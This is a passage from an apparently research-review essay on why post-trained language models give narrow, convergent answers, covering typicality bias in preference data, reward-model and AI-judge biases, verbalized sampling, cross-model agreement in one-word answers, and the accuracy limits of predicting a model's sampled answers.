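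The hypothesis matters most for answers of equal quality, where typicality is supposed to decide which one raters prefer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides some evidence about such answers. The researchers collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests and had 25 people rate every response. They compared the average ratings with likelihoods under 56 language models, scores from six reward models and ratings by four AI judges. All three agreed much less with the human ratings when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality.

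This suggests that likelihood predicts ratings partly because it tracks quality. The result doesn't rule out a typicality bias, because any correlation tends to shrink when the ratings cover a narrower range. The paper also offers another explanation for narrowing. Reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally well on average, so training favours the higher-scoring one. These errors could make one answer dominant even if raters shared no bias.

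### Whose taste does a reward model learn?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already learned which text is common. A preference for typical text could therefore come from that model rather than from the raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested how ten reward models scored individual words as responses to prompts about the best, greatest or worst thing. More frequent English words tended to score higher. The relationship was statistically clear in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This is partly because common words are often positive. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the relationship was clear in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect that the underlying language model's knowledge of word frequency affects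 the scores.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect with full answers: reward models ranked text from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This remained true when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so the raters' choices cannot fully explain it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a measure that would help separate the possible sources. It compares a text's likelihood under one model with its likelihood under a panel of other models, and checks whether the reward rises with the difference. Text in one model's particular style would score higher on this measure than text that is typical of all the models.

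Many developers now use AI judges in place of human raters, and these judges seem to favor likely text more strongly than people do. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared the choices of AI judges with those of people, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. They grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Four of the six judges in the main comparison favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written the answer. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges seem to favor their own answers because those answers are familiar to them.

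Familiarity only partly explains these judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined pairs of answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. Correlations of that size account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. The judge also favored English over Chinese at the same difference in perplexity.

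Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training gives models this preference for predictable text. They had every stage of OLMo 2 and Zephyr judge 200 pairs of short stories written by the other model family, and measured how much predictability affected the choices, with length held constant. When the models were asked which story was better, no post-trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The data do not rule out an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Post-training therefore adds little to the preference in these models, but a reward model trained on human choices might behave differently.

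### How much of the narrowing could it explain?

A typicality bias in preference data can act directly only during preference tuning, and many models narrow before that. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements of poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, embedding diversity fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT accounts for 71% of that drop and DPO for 29%. Even if typicality bias caused all the narrowing during DPO, it would explain less than a third of the drop, unless a similar bias had also shaped the SFT examples.

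The share is larger in other tests. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose among a few options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They then measured the fraction of answers that would have to change for the actual distribution to match the requested one. For OLMo 2, this fraction averaged 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO added about the same amount. But it also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF.

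SFT data can make one answer dominant even if raters don't prefer it. Many models write stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model would repeat the pattern whether a person liked those stories or another model produced them in bulk.

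Preference tuning can also narrow answers without human raters, as it did in the Olmo 3 Instruct model that Karouzos and colleagues studied. That model's preference pairs may still favor typical text, as UltraFeedback does. If so, typicality bias in the preference data would be the cause, but the psychology of human raters would contribute at most indirectly.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's measurements of the models as writers allow a more direct check. If preference tuning pushes a model toward text that is typical in general, its stories should become more predictable to an unrelated base model. Measured with the OLMo 2 base model, surprisal per token was 24.9% lower for Zephyr's stories after SFT and 24.0% lower after DPO than for stories by Zephyr's base model. For OLMo 2's stories, measured with the Mistral base model, the reductions were 9.2% and 7.0%. The stories had therefore become more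 predictable by the end of SFT, and DPO did not add to the change, even though Zephyr's developers used UltraFeedback, which favors likely answers, for this stage.

DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured this as the trained model's surprise minus its base model's, so a negative value means that the stories were easier for the trained model to predict. For OLMo 2's stories, the difference fell from −0.12 after SFT to −0.57 after DPO. DPO thus seems to have moved each model toward a style specific to its training, which a bias toward generally typical text would not produce. The evidence comes from two small families and ten story prompts, and average surprise doesn't measure how often two samples agree. Still, it suggests that the typicality term is not the main way DPO influences these models' stories.

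The hypothesis also predicts that the base model's most common answer will become the assistant's most common answer. That often happens, as with the number 7 and many of the one-word answers in Parikh's census. But other mechanisms would produce the same result, including the feedback in reinforcement learning and the way SFT amplifies existing preferences.

Only an experiment that changes the preference data could show how much typicality bias contributes to the narrowing. A researcher could train two copies of the same SFT model, one on ordinary human preferences and one on pairs chosen so that the preferred answers were no more likely than the rejected ones. If the pairs were otherwise equal in quality, the difference in diversity between the two models would measure the effect. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work. Their regressions show that ratings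 and likelihood are related, and their formula shows that such a relationship could narrow a model's answers, but neither measures how much it has done so.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way to recover variety without further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. The user can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requiring each probability to be below 10%.

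Zhang and colleagues explain the method by considering a model so narrow that it always gives the most likely reply. If the prompt asks for one joke, the reply is always the same joke. If it asks for five jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply contains five different jokes, and a program can pick one using those probabilities. They prove that this could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly if the stated probabilities were right, and that small errors in the probabilities would cause only small errors in the result. A plain list has no probabilities, so a program would have to give every item the same chance. The proof assumes that the model can state suitable probabilities, which has to be tested separately.

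The researchers compared several kinds of prompt for generating poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses on each of 100 topics. The table gives embedding diversity, averaged across models.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly for one answer at a time. Human raters also judged its outputs more varied on all three tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version lowered writing quality somewhat in smaller models, but versions that added reasoning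 or further turns of conversation avoided this and improved quality in larger models.

Most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once. Asking for a plain list produced 66% of the gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. In a list, the earlier answers are part of the model's input, so it can avoid repeating them, much as tuned models avoided repeats when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers. The diversity scores include differences between answers in the same list, so they don't show that two separate requests would produce different lists.

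Factual questions with many correct answers gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and collected 100 answers to each with every method. Direct requests produced 10% of the possible correct answers on average, lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. The share of answers that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. Direct requests for a US state gave California 95% of the time. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the states, averaged over ten requests, were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of training text.

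In the experiment with Tulu 3, verbalized sampling gave a diversity score of about 30% at every stage of post-training. After DPO, it retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. A tuned model can therefore still produce many of the alternatives it rarely gives when asked for a single answer. For poems, however, a diversity score doesn't show whether these are alternatives the base model would have produced or new ones prompted by the unusual request.

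Jang and colleagues tested the method independently with GPT-4o. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model answered A in all 200 calls. They tried eight ways of asking for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions for random sampling, and the average distance from the requested distributions was at least 0.43 with each. The distance fell to 0.03 when they asked for either a list of examples or stated probabilities. This test is easy, because the prompt contains the correct probabilities and the model only has to repeat them.

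A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys and required the model to supply the distribution of answers itself. Jang and colleagues first followed the usual method, in which the model answers each question as 100 different simulated people. The distance from the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for the overall distribution. Repeated answers explain part of the difference. When the model was called 50 times for the same simulated person and question, 57% of these combinations produced the same answer every time. A tuned model can therefore describe variation in a population even when its individual answers fail to reproduce it.

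Raising the temperature could not have recovered this variation. For some of the stated distributions, GPT-4o assigned its top answer more than a million times the probability of the next one. A 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2. Karouzos and colleagues conclude more broadly that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of diversity, but their evidence comes from the test without written reasoning, and they did not try asking for several answers. Verbalized sampling is an exception for users who can work with a set of answers, but it does not change how the model responds to an ordinary request.

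The probabilities a model states may also have little to do with how likely its answers are. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a single story with a probability below 10%, an instruction much like the one used in verbalized sampling. These stories were no less predictable to an outside base model than ordinary ones, and in only 11 of 29 pairs was the requested story the less predictable of the two. Zephyr tended to respond with melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may well be predictable to a base model. Zephyr is much smaller than the models that gained most in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so larger models may follow the instruction better.

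Zhang and colleagues derived verbalized sampling from their theory of typicality bias, but the method's success is not evidence for that theory. It should work whenever training makes alternatives less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them. Narrow SFT data, a low β or chance amplification during reinforcement learning could all do this. In the Tulu 3 experiment, verbalized sampling raised diversity from 20.8% to about 30% after SFT, before the model had learned from any preference pairs. So at least some of the variety the method recovers was lost for reasons other than a bias in the preference data.

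## Do models from different companies settle on the same answers?

If models from different companies tend to give the same answers, samples from one model are evidence about the others. This would help someone predict the answers of a model they cannot sample, perhaps because it is unreleased or a competitor runs it. It isn't enough for each model to repeat itself, since each might repeat a different answer.

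Models from different companies tend to give the same answers to short questions that have many acceptable answers. The best evidence is Parikh's One-Word Census, because it counts exact matches instead of scoring how similar texts are. The October 2026 version covers 105 models released over five years by more than 20 developers, and nearly all of them answered each of the 96 prompts eight times.

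### Oak, hammer and serendipity

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the models' responses. These answers included Sahara for deserts (99%), Everest for mountains (96%), oak for trees (95%), hammer for tools (95%), Toyota for car brands (94%) and carrot for vegetables (92%). In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The models agreed least on virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at 23%.

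The least restrictive prompt was "Pick a word." The models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time and "apple," the next most common answer, 5% of the time. They gave 122 different words in all.

If 95% of all the models' answers are "oak", the models can differ only a little, so someone who knows nothing about a particular model can still confidently guess "oak". A pooled share of 46% is less useful because it does not show how the answers are divided among the models.

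The agreement is not due to small or unusual models. The average modal share was 64% among the 87 models from the major American, Chinese and enterprise developers and 56% among the other 18. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 categories.

### Predicting one model from all the others

Parikh scores each model by its answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely its answers are given what all the other models said. The surprisal of an answer a is

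s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers. Adding one keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers naming ten kinds of tree, with 790 oaks and one birch. The surprisal is then 0.09 bits for "oak" and 8.7 bits for "birch". A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers.

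The score also measures how hard it is to predict the model's answers from those of the other models. It is the average penalty for a forecaster who uses the other models' answers as probabilities. Under a standard scoring rule, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the model's actual answer. A score of 1 bit means the forecaster gave the model's answers a probability of one half on (geometric) average, and each further bit halves that probability.

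The table shows six models from Parikh's scorecard. The third column gives how often someone would be right by always guessing the other models' most common answer.

| Model | Surprisal in bits | Answers that match the others' favorite | Different answers in eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 79% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 70% | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 59% | 1.6 |
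| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 57% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 45% | 3.6 |
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 27% | 5.0 |

That guess would be right 64% of the time for the median model on the full scorecard. This is a high rate for someone who has never sampled the model, given how many answers each prompt allows.

The last column separates two reasons why the guess can fail. Phi-4 gives many different answers, so it is hard to predict by any method. Claude Fable 5 repeats itself about as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, but its most common answers often differ from those of other models. A few samples from Fable 5 would therefore help predict its answers far more than thousands from other models.

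A model that gives varied answers can still have the same most likely answers as other models. WizardLM-2, a community-tuned model, scored 3.04 bits at the normal temperature but only 0.94 at temperature 0, the lowest score of any model in that test. So its most likely answers were very conventional, and the variety came from sampling.

### Shared second choices

Models that don't give the most common answer often give the same alternative. Tesla accounts for 95% of the inventors other than Edison, mustard for 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango for 77% of the fruits other than apple. Some of these shares may come from only a few models. When the most common answer makes up 95% of about 830 answers, only about 40 remain, and five models that always give the same answer could supply them all.

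Asking models for something unusual mostly produces a different shared favorite. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit," durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. The models named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the prompt just asked for a fruit.

Models still differ enough to be told apart. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from their one-token answers to requests such as a random number, a color or a coin flip, in four languages. *Forty Questions* (2026) does so from one-word answers. Identification can work even when two models have the same most common answer, because it uses the whole distribution of answers. Related models share particular rare answers more often than their overall rates of rare answers would predict, although Parikh could not establish this for any single pair.

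### Are people this uniform?

The models agreed with each other more than a comparable set of American undergraduates did. Parikh compared the census with norms published in 2004 by the psychologists Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky, who asked students to list members of a category and recorded what each student wrote first. Across the 20 categories that the two studies share, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For instance, only 31% of the students wrote oak as their first tree.

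The largest exception was countries. Two thirds of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. The models also rarely gave some of the students' common second choices. For example, 14% of the students named orange as their first fruit, but the models gave it in only three of 828 answers.

These figures pool eight answers from each model but use only one from each student. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete data on people. The leading answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. The two groups had the same leading answer in only five of the 14 categories, so predicting a model's answer from what most people would say will often give the wrong result.

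The comparison isn't exact. The students were writing a list, while the models had to give one answer. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader one would probably vary more. But the shared categories tend to have an obvious example, which raises the models' figure. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Frequency, wording and reasoning

How common a word is in written English doesn't explain most of the models' favorite answers. Parikh checked the answers against a standard list of word frequencies and found that the favorite was the most frequent word models gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot," but it made up only four of the 828 vegetables that models named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen in proportion to word frequency, the usual favorite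 would have averaged 12% of the answers instead of 63%.

Frequency does have some influence, since models tended to give the more common words in a category more often. The test also uses a word's frequency in all contexts, so "oak" could still be the usual choice when a writer needs an example of a tree, and "serendipity" could be the usual choice in lists of favorite words.

Small changes in wording can affect the answer more than which company made the model. Asking for "a precious stone" instead of a gemstone, for example, nearly tripled diamond's share of the answers. Anyone predicting one model's answers from another's therefore has to use the same prompt, because one model's answer of "sapphire" to the gemstone prompt is a poor guide to how another model would answer the "precious stone" prompt.

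A model's settings also affect how conventional its answers are. In 25 of the models, users can switch off the written reasoning that comes before the answer, and 22 of these gave more conventional answers with their usual settings than without reasoning. The average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, so answers given with the usual settings were about one and a half times as likely, given what other models say. Karouzos and colleagues found that skipping the reasoning hardly changed the variety of Olmo 3's answers, but they tested only one model family and measured how much a model's own answers vary, not how far they are from other models' answers.

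### Longer answers and the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known claim that models converge comes from Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind*, which covers longer answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. The average embedding similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto. When models were asked for metaphors about time, their answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

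Schaeffer and colleagues object that two answers to the same prompt can have a similarity above 0.8, the threshold for convergence, even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of answers with different ideas was 0.72 when the researchers identified the ideas by grouping the embeddings, and 0.70 when a language model labeled the text. Answers with different ideas would therefore score near the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

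This objection explains only part of the effect. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original figure comes from pairs written by the same model, so the remaining effect is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves.

A second measure in the original study does compare models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from 25 models and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would come from about 22. The average of eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, but nobody knows what the average would be for 25 different people.

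Labeling responses by content shows clearer agreement between models, at least for metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the river, the dominant image in their own set of metaphors, also appeared in 90.2% of the original study's 2,150 responses, which came from 43 other models. Weaving, the supposed second group, appeared in only 3.3%. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that fit a single idea.

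Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human writing. They tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them. Other studies do include human answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

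*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extends the comparison to 23 models and 13 languages. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. As in the census, another model's answers therefore help predict a model's answers, but less well than the model's own do. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) turns this comparison into a score, which is 1 when two models' answers differ no more than one model's own samples do, and 0 when they differ as much as random pairs.

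Models from different companies share some word habits, but predicting others requires knowing the model family. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.13 million poems with 16 open models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Poems by one model also had more words in common than poems by randomly chosen models with the same form and topic.

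### Choosing the same sentences

Ranking sentences by importance has no correct answer, but it is a less trivial choice than a one-word answer, and the results are easier to compare than creative writing. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in 120 web documents this way and kept the top fifth. They compared these sentences with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes.

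The researchers subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length, because two people may both choose early or long sentences without sharing any view of the content. The remaining overlap was 4.0% of the chosen sentences for two readers, 9.3% for the median pair of models, and 20.3% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In the median document, each reader or model chose 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had about four in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly nine, about six of which would be expected from position and length.

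GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 when the researchers compared it with a second run of itself, so Claude Opus 5 agreed with GPT-5.4 about three quarters as much as GPT-5.4 agreed with itself. But the smallest models agreed with one another only about as much as two readers did.

The models all had the same instruction and the readers had none, which probably explains part of the difference. When the researchers told a model to predict what a reader would mark, instead of choosing what was important, its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 39% of the usual level. The selection method also matters, because the models' sets contained their top choices, while the researchers randomly dropped sentences from readers who had marked too many. Treating the models the same way halved the gap between models and readers.

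### Are models becoming more alike?

If agreement between models is growing, samples from today's models should become a better guide to future ones, but the evidence on whether it is growing conflicts. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. In a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

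Nakayashiki and Watanabe also found a rise, from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. But their 2026 group was mostly large commercial models, while their 2024 group was mostly open ones, so they could not tell whether the models' age or type explained the rise.

Parikh found that among 58 models from six major providers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers. But each provider's releases mix flagship models with small, fast ones. When Parikh compared models only within the same tier, the correlation between release order and surprisal shrank from −0.27 to −0.12, a value that could easily be due to chance.

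There was no overall trend, but some models moved in opposite directions. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest surprisal in the census, and the next few Opus releases stayed close to it. Some later Claude models moved away from the consensus, with scores of 1.67 for Opus 5, 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. Others stayed near it, including Sonnet 5 (1.19) and Fable 5.1 (1.30).

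Patel and colleagues did not control for tier. They also used one answer per prompt and compared whole texts, so similar formats or lengths could explain some of the fall in distance. Models may therefore be converging in writing style but not in the answers they choose.

### Shared text, shared synthetic data or similar tuning

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which could give the models the same preferences from the start. The open base models that Parikh tested already ranked many of the usual favorites first. However, Fortier and colleagues report that an answer's frequency in the training text does not by itself predict which answer a model converges on. Their base models also differed in their metaphors for time, with one favoring a river and two a thief.

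Models may also give the same answers because they learn from one another's output. Developers train models on answers from existing ones, and the web contains more and more text by chatbots. Jiang and colleagues mention this kind of contamination as a possible cause. "Serendipity" appeared in an OLMo model's output only after supervised fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation, but one word in one model is weak evidence.

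Companies also tune their models in similar ways and for similar purposes, so the models may grow alike even if they never learn from the same examples. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 are the clearest sign that training after the base model matters. They share a base model, but their surprisal scores are 1.61 and 3.23, and their most common answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories.

None of these studies separates the three causes. Patel and colleagues say that their method cannot account for shared data, common techniques or training on other models' outputs. In the census, size, age and the amount of tuning vary together. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that pairs of models from different countries agreed as much as pairs from the same country. This is evidence against an effect of national differences in training text, but it doesn't rule out that models agree because they train on the same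 international text.

An outsider can use the agreement between current models without knowing its cause, but the cause matters when a company changes its training. If shared public text caused the agreement, most favorite answers should stay the same after a new round of tuning, but later training changed about four in ten of DeepSeek's.

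## How accurate can a predictor be when samples agree?

Answers from other companies' models are only a rough guide to what a particular model will say. The best information a predictor could have, short of seeing the answer itself, is the exact prompt and the exact probability of every possible answer. The predictor would still have to guess the random draw that produces the next sample, which sets an easily calculated limit on its accuracy.

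### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A predictor who always guesses A will be right half the time. Guessing B or C now and then doesn't help. If the predictor guesses answer a with probability g(a) and the model gives it with probability p(a), the guess matches the answer with probability

Σ g(a) p(a)

A predictor's expected accuracy is a weighted average of the model's probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, the modal share. This limit applies to any predictor without access to the random draw, no matter how much they know about the model.

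*Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) expresses the same ceiling as a "min-entropy", which is the surprise of the most likely outcome. Ordinary entropy doesn't determine the ceiling because sets of answers with similar entropy can have very different shares for the most common answer, as the metaphors about time showed.

A predictor who can see the random draw can be more accurate than one who knows only the probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with probability one third. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains no advantage, but one who can also predict the robot's random number generator wins every game.

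Some randomness remains in a language model's answers even when the model always takes its most likely next token. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated prompts under this setting in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, and between 0.2% and 4.9% of the repeats differed in whether the answer was correct. This happens because the software and hardware that run the models don't compute exactly the same thing each time.

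### Running one copy

If a model samples its answers, guessing its most likely answer (the mode) predicts it more accurately than running a copy and reporting the copy's answer. The copy and the original both give answer a with probability p(a)², so they agree with probability Σ p(a)². Skobelev and colleagues used this match probability to study imitation.

| Answer probabilities | Guess the modal answer | Report one copy's answer |
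|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 90%, 7%, 3% | 90% | 82% |

The copy method does worse than guessing the mode because the copy sometimes gives a rare answer when the original will probably give a different one. If the modal share is m, the copy and the original both give the modal answer with probability m², so the copy method fails at most 1 − m² of the time. That equals (1 − m)(1 + m), which is less than twice the failure rate of guessing the mode, 1 − m. When samples agree closely, the copy method fails nearly twice as often as guessing the mode. At a modal share of 99%, for example, it fails about 2% of the time instead of 1%.

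### Finding the mode

A predictor can reach the ceiling only if it knows which answer is the mode, and low variance alone doesn't tell it that. Suppose a model always gives the same one of three answers, and the predictor doesn't know which. The ceiling is 100%, but the predictor's first guess has only a one in three chance of being right, the same as for a model that picks at random. After seeing one sample, the predictor can predict the repetitive model perfectly, but its chance of predicting the random model is still one in three.

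A few samples are enough when one answer dominates. With two possible answers at 90% and 10%, the majority of five samples is the true mode with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

The three terms are the chances that the common answer appears five, four and three times. The table compares this case with a 60–40 split. "Finds the mode" is the chance that the majority answer is the true mode, and "predicts the next" is the chance that the majority answer matches a new sample.

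| Samples | 90–10: finds the mode | 90–10: predicts the next | 60–40: finds the mode | 60–40: predicts the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 65% | 53% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 100% | 60% |

Five samples bring a predictor of the 90–10 model within one percentage point of the highest possible accuracy. A predictor of the 60–40 model would need about 130 samples to be 99% sure of the model's most likely answer, and would still be wrong about 40% of the time when predicting the next answer.

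The number of samples needed to find the most common answer depends on the gap between its share and that of the second most common answer, which is 0.8 for a 90–10 split and 0.2 for a 60–40 split. According to *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025), 2 ln(1/δ)/gap² samples are enough to find the most common answer with an error probability of at most δ. For a 1% error, this gives 15 samples at 90–10 and about 230 at 60–40. The bound is conservative, but it correctly reflects that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that no method can avoid this dependence on the gap when there are two possible answers.

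Liu and colleagues compare sampling a model to drawing colored balls from a bag with replacement, where each color is a different answer. Their method stops early when the same answer keeps coming up and gives up when the answers look too evenly mixed for the remaining budget. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it used 22.3% fewer samples than always taking eight per problem, but declined to answer 18.8% of the problems. They tested a version with no proven error rate because the version with one would have needed far more samples.

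Most of this research is about getting correct answers, and a model's most common answer can be wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that a majority vote converges on that answer whether or not it is right, so more samples can't correct the kind of misconception that the Olmo 3 models settled on in TruthfulQA. But the most common answer is still the best guess at what the model will say next, so a model that reliably makes the same mistake is as easy to predict as one that is reliably right.

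All these calculations assume that each sample comes from the same distribution as the answer to be predicted. That assumption can fail if the provider updates the model without notice or the predictor uses the wrong prompt.

### Not knowing the wording

Suppose a model always answers A to one wording of a question and always answers B to another. Its answers have no variance under either wording. A predictor who knows which wording the user will choose can be right every time, but one who thinks the two wordings equally likely will be right half the time, whichever answer they guess.

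*Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* gives the general formula for the accuracy of a predictor who observes something relevant before guessing. If the predictor sees the wording, its accuracy is the average of the modal shares under each wording, weighted by how likely each wording is. Here that gives ½ × 100% + ½ × 100% = 100%. A predictor who doesn't see the wording has to average the answer probabilities over the wordings before choosing the most likely answer. This gives 50% for A and 50% for B, so its accuracy is 50%. According to *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026), learning which of d wordings applies can multiply the predictor's accuracy by at most d. This example reaches that limit because there are two wordings and the accuracy doubles.

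Low variance can make a predictor less accurate if they sample with the wrong wording. If the model favors A 60–40 under one wording and B 60–40 under the other, a sample taken under one wording matches an answer under the other 48% of the time. If both splits are 90–10, they match 18% of the time. If the model never varies under either wording, the samples all agree with each other but never match the answer under the other wording.

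Faghih and colleagues measured how the two kinds of uncertainty compare. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with each question put in seven wordings that meant the same thing and sampled five times per wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording differed than when it was the same. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. Someone who ran one copy of the model to predict whether it would get a question right would be wrong at the first rate if they used the same wording and at the second if they used a paraphrase. These rates understate how often the answers themselves differed, since two wrong answers can be different.

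Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that performance varied much less across templates when an AI judge graded the answers, because rigid matching had rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. This is less of a concern for the TruthfulQA result, since Faghih and colleagues used AI judges to grade those answers.

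Survey questions with numbered answers mostly avoid the scoring problem. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions about values. They repeated one version of the prompt ten times, then tried 30 versions that varied the tone and the description of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or a world citizen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer to each question in all ten repeats, but it was run at deterministic settings, so the repeats are little evidence of how much its answers usually vary. Across the 30 versions, its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable did vary, with a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

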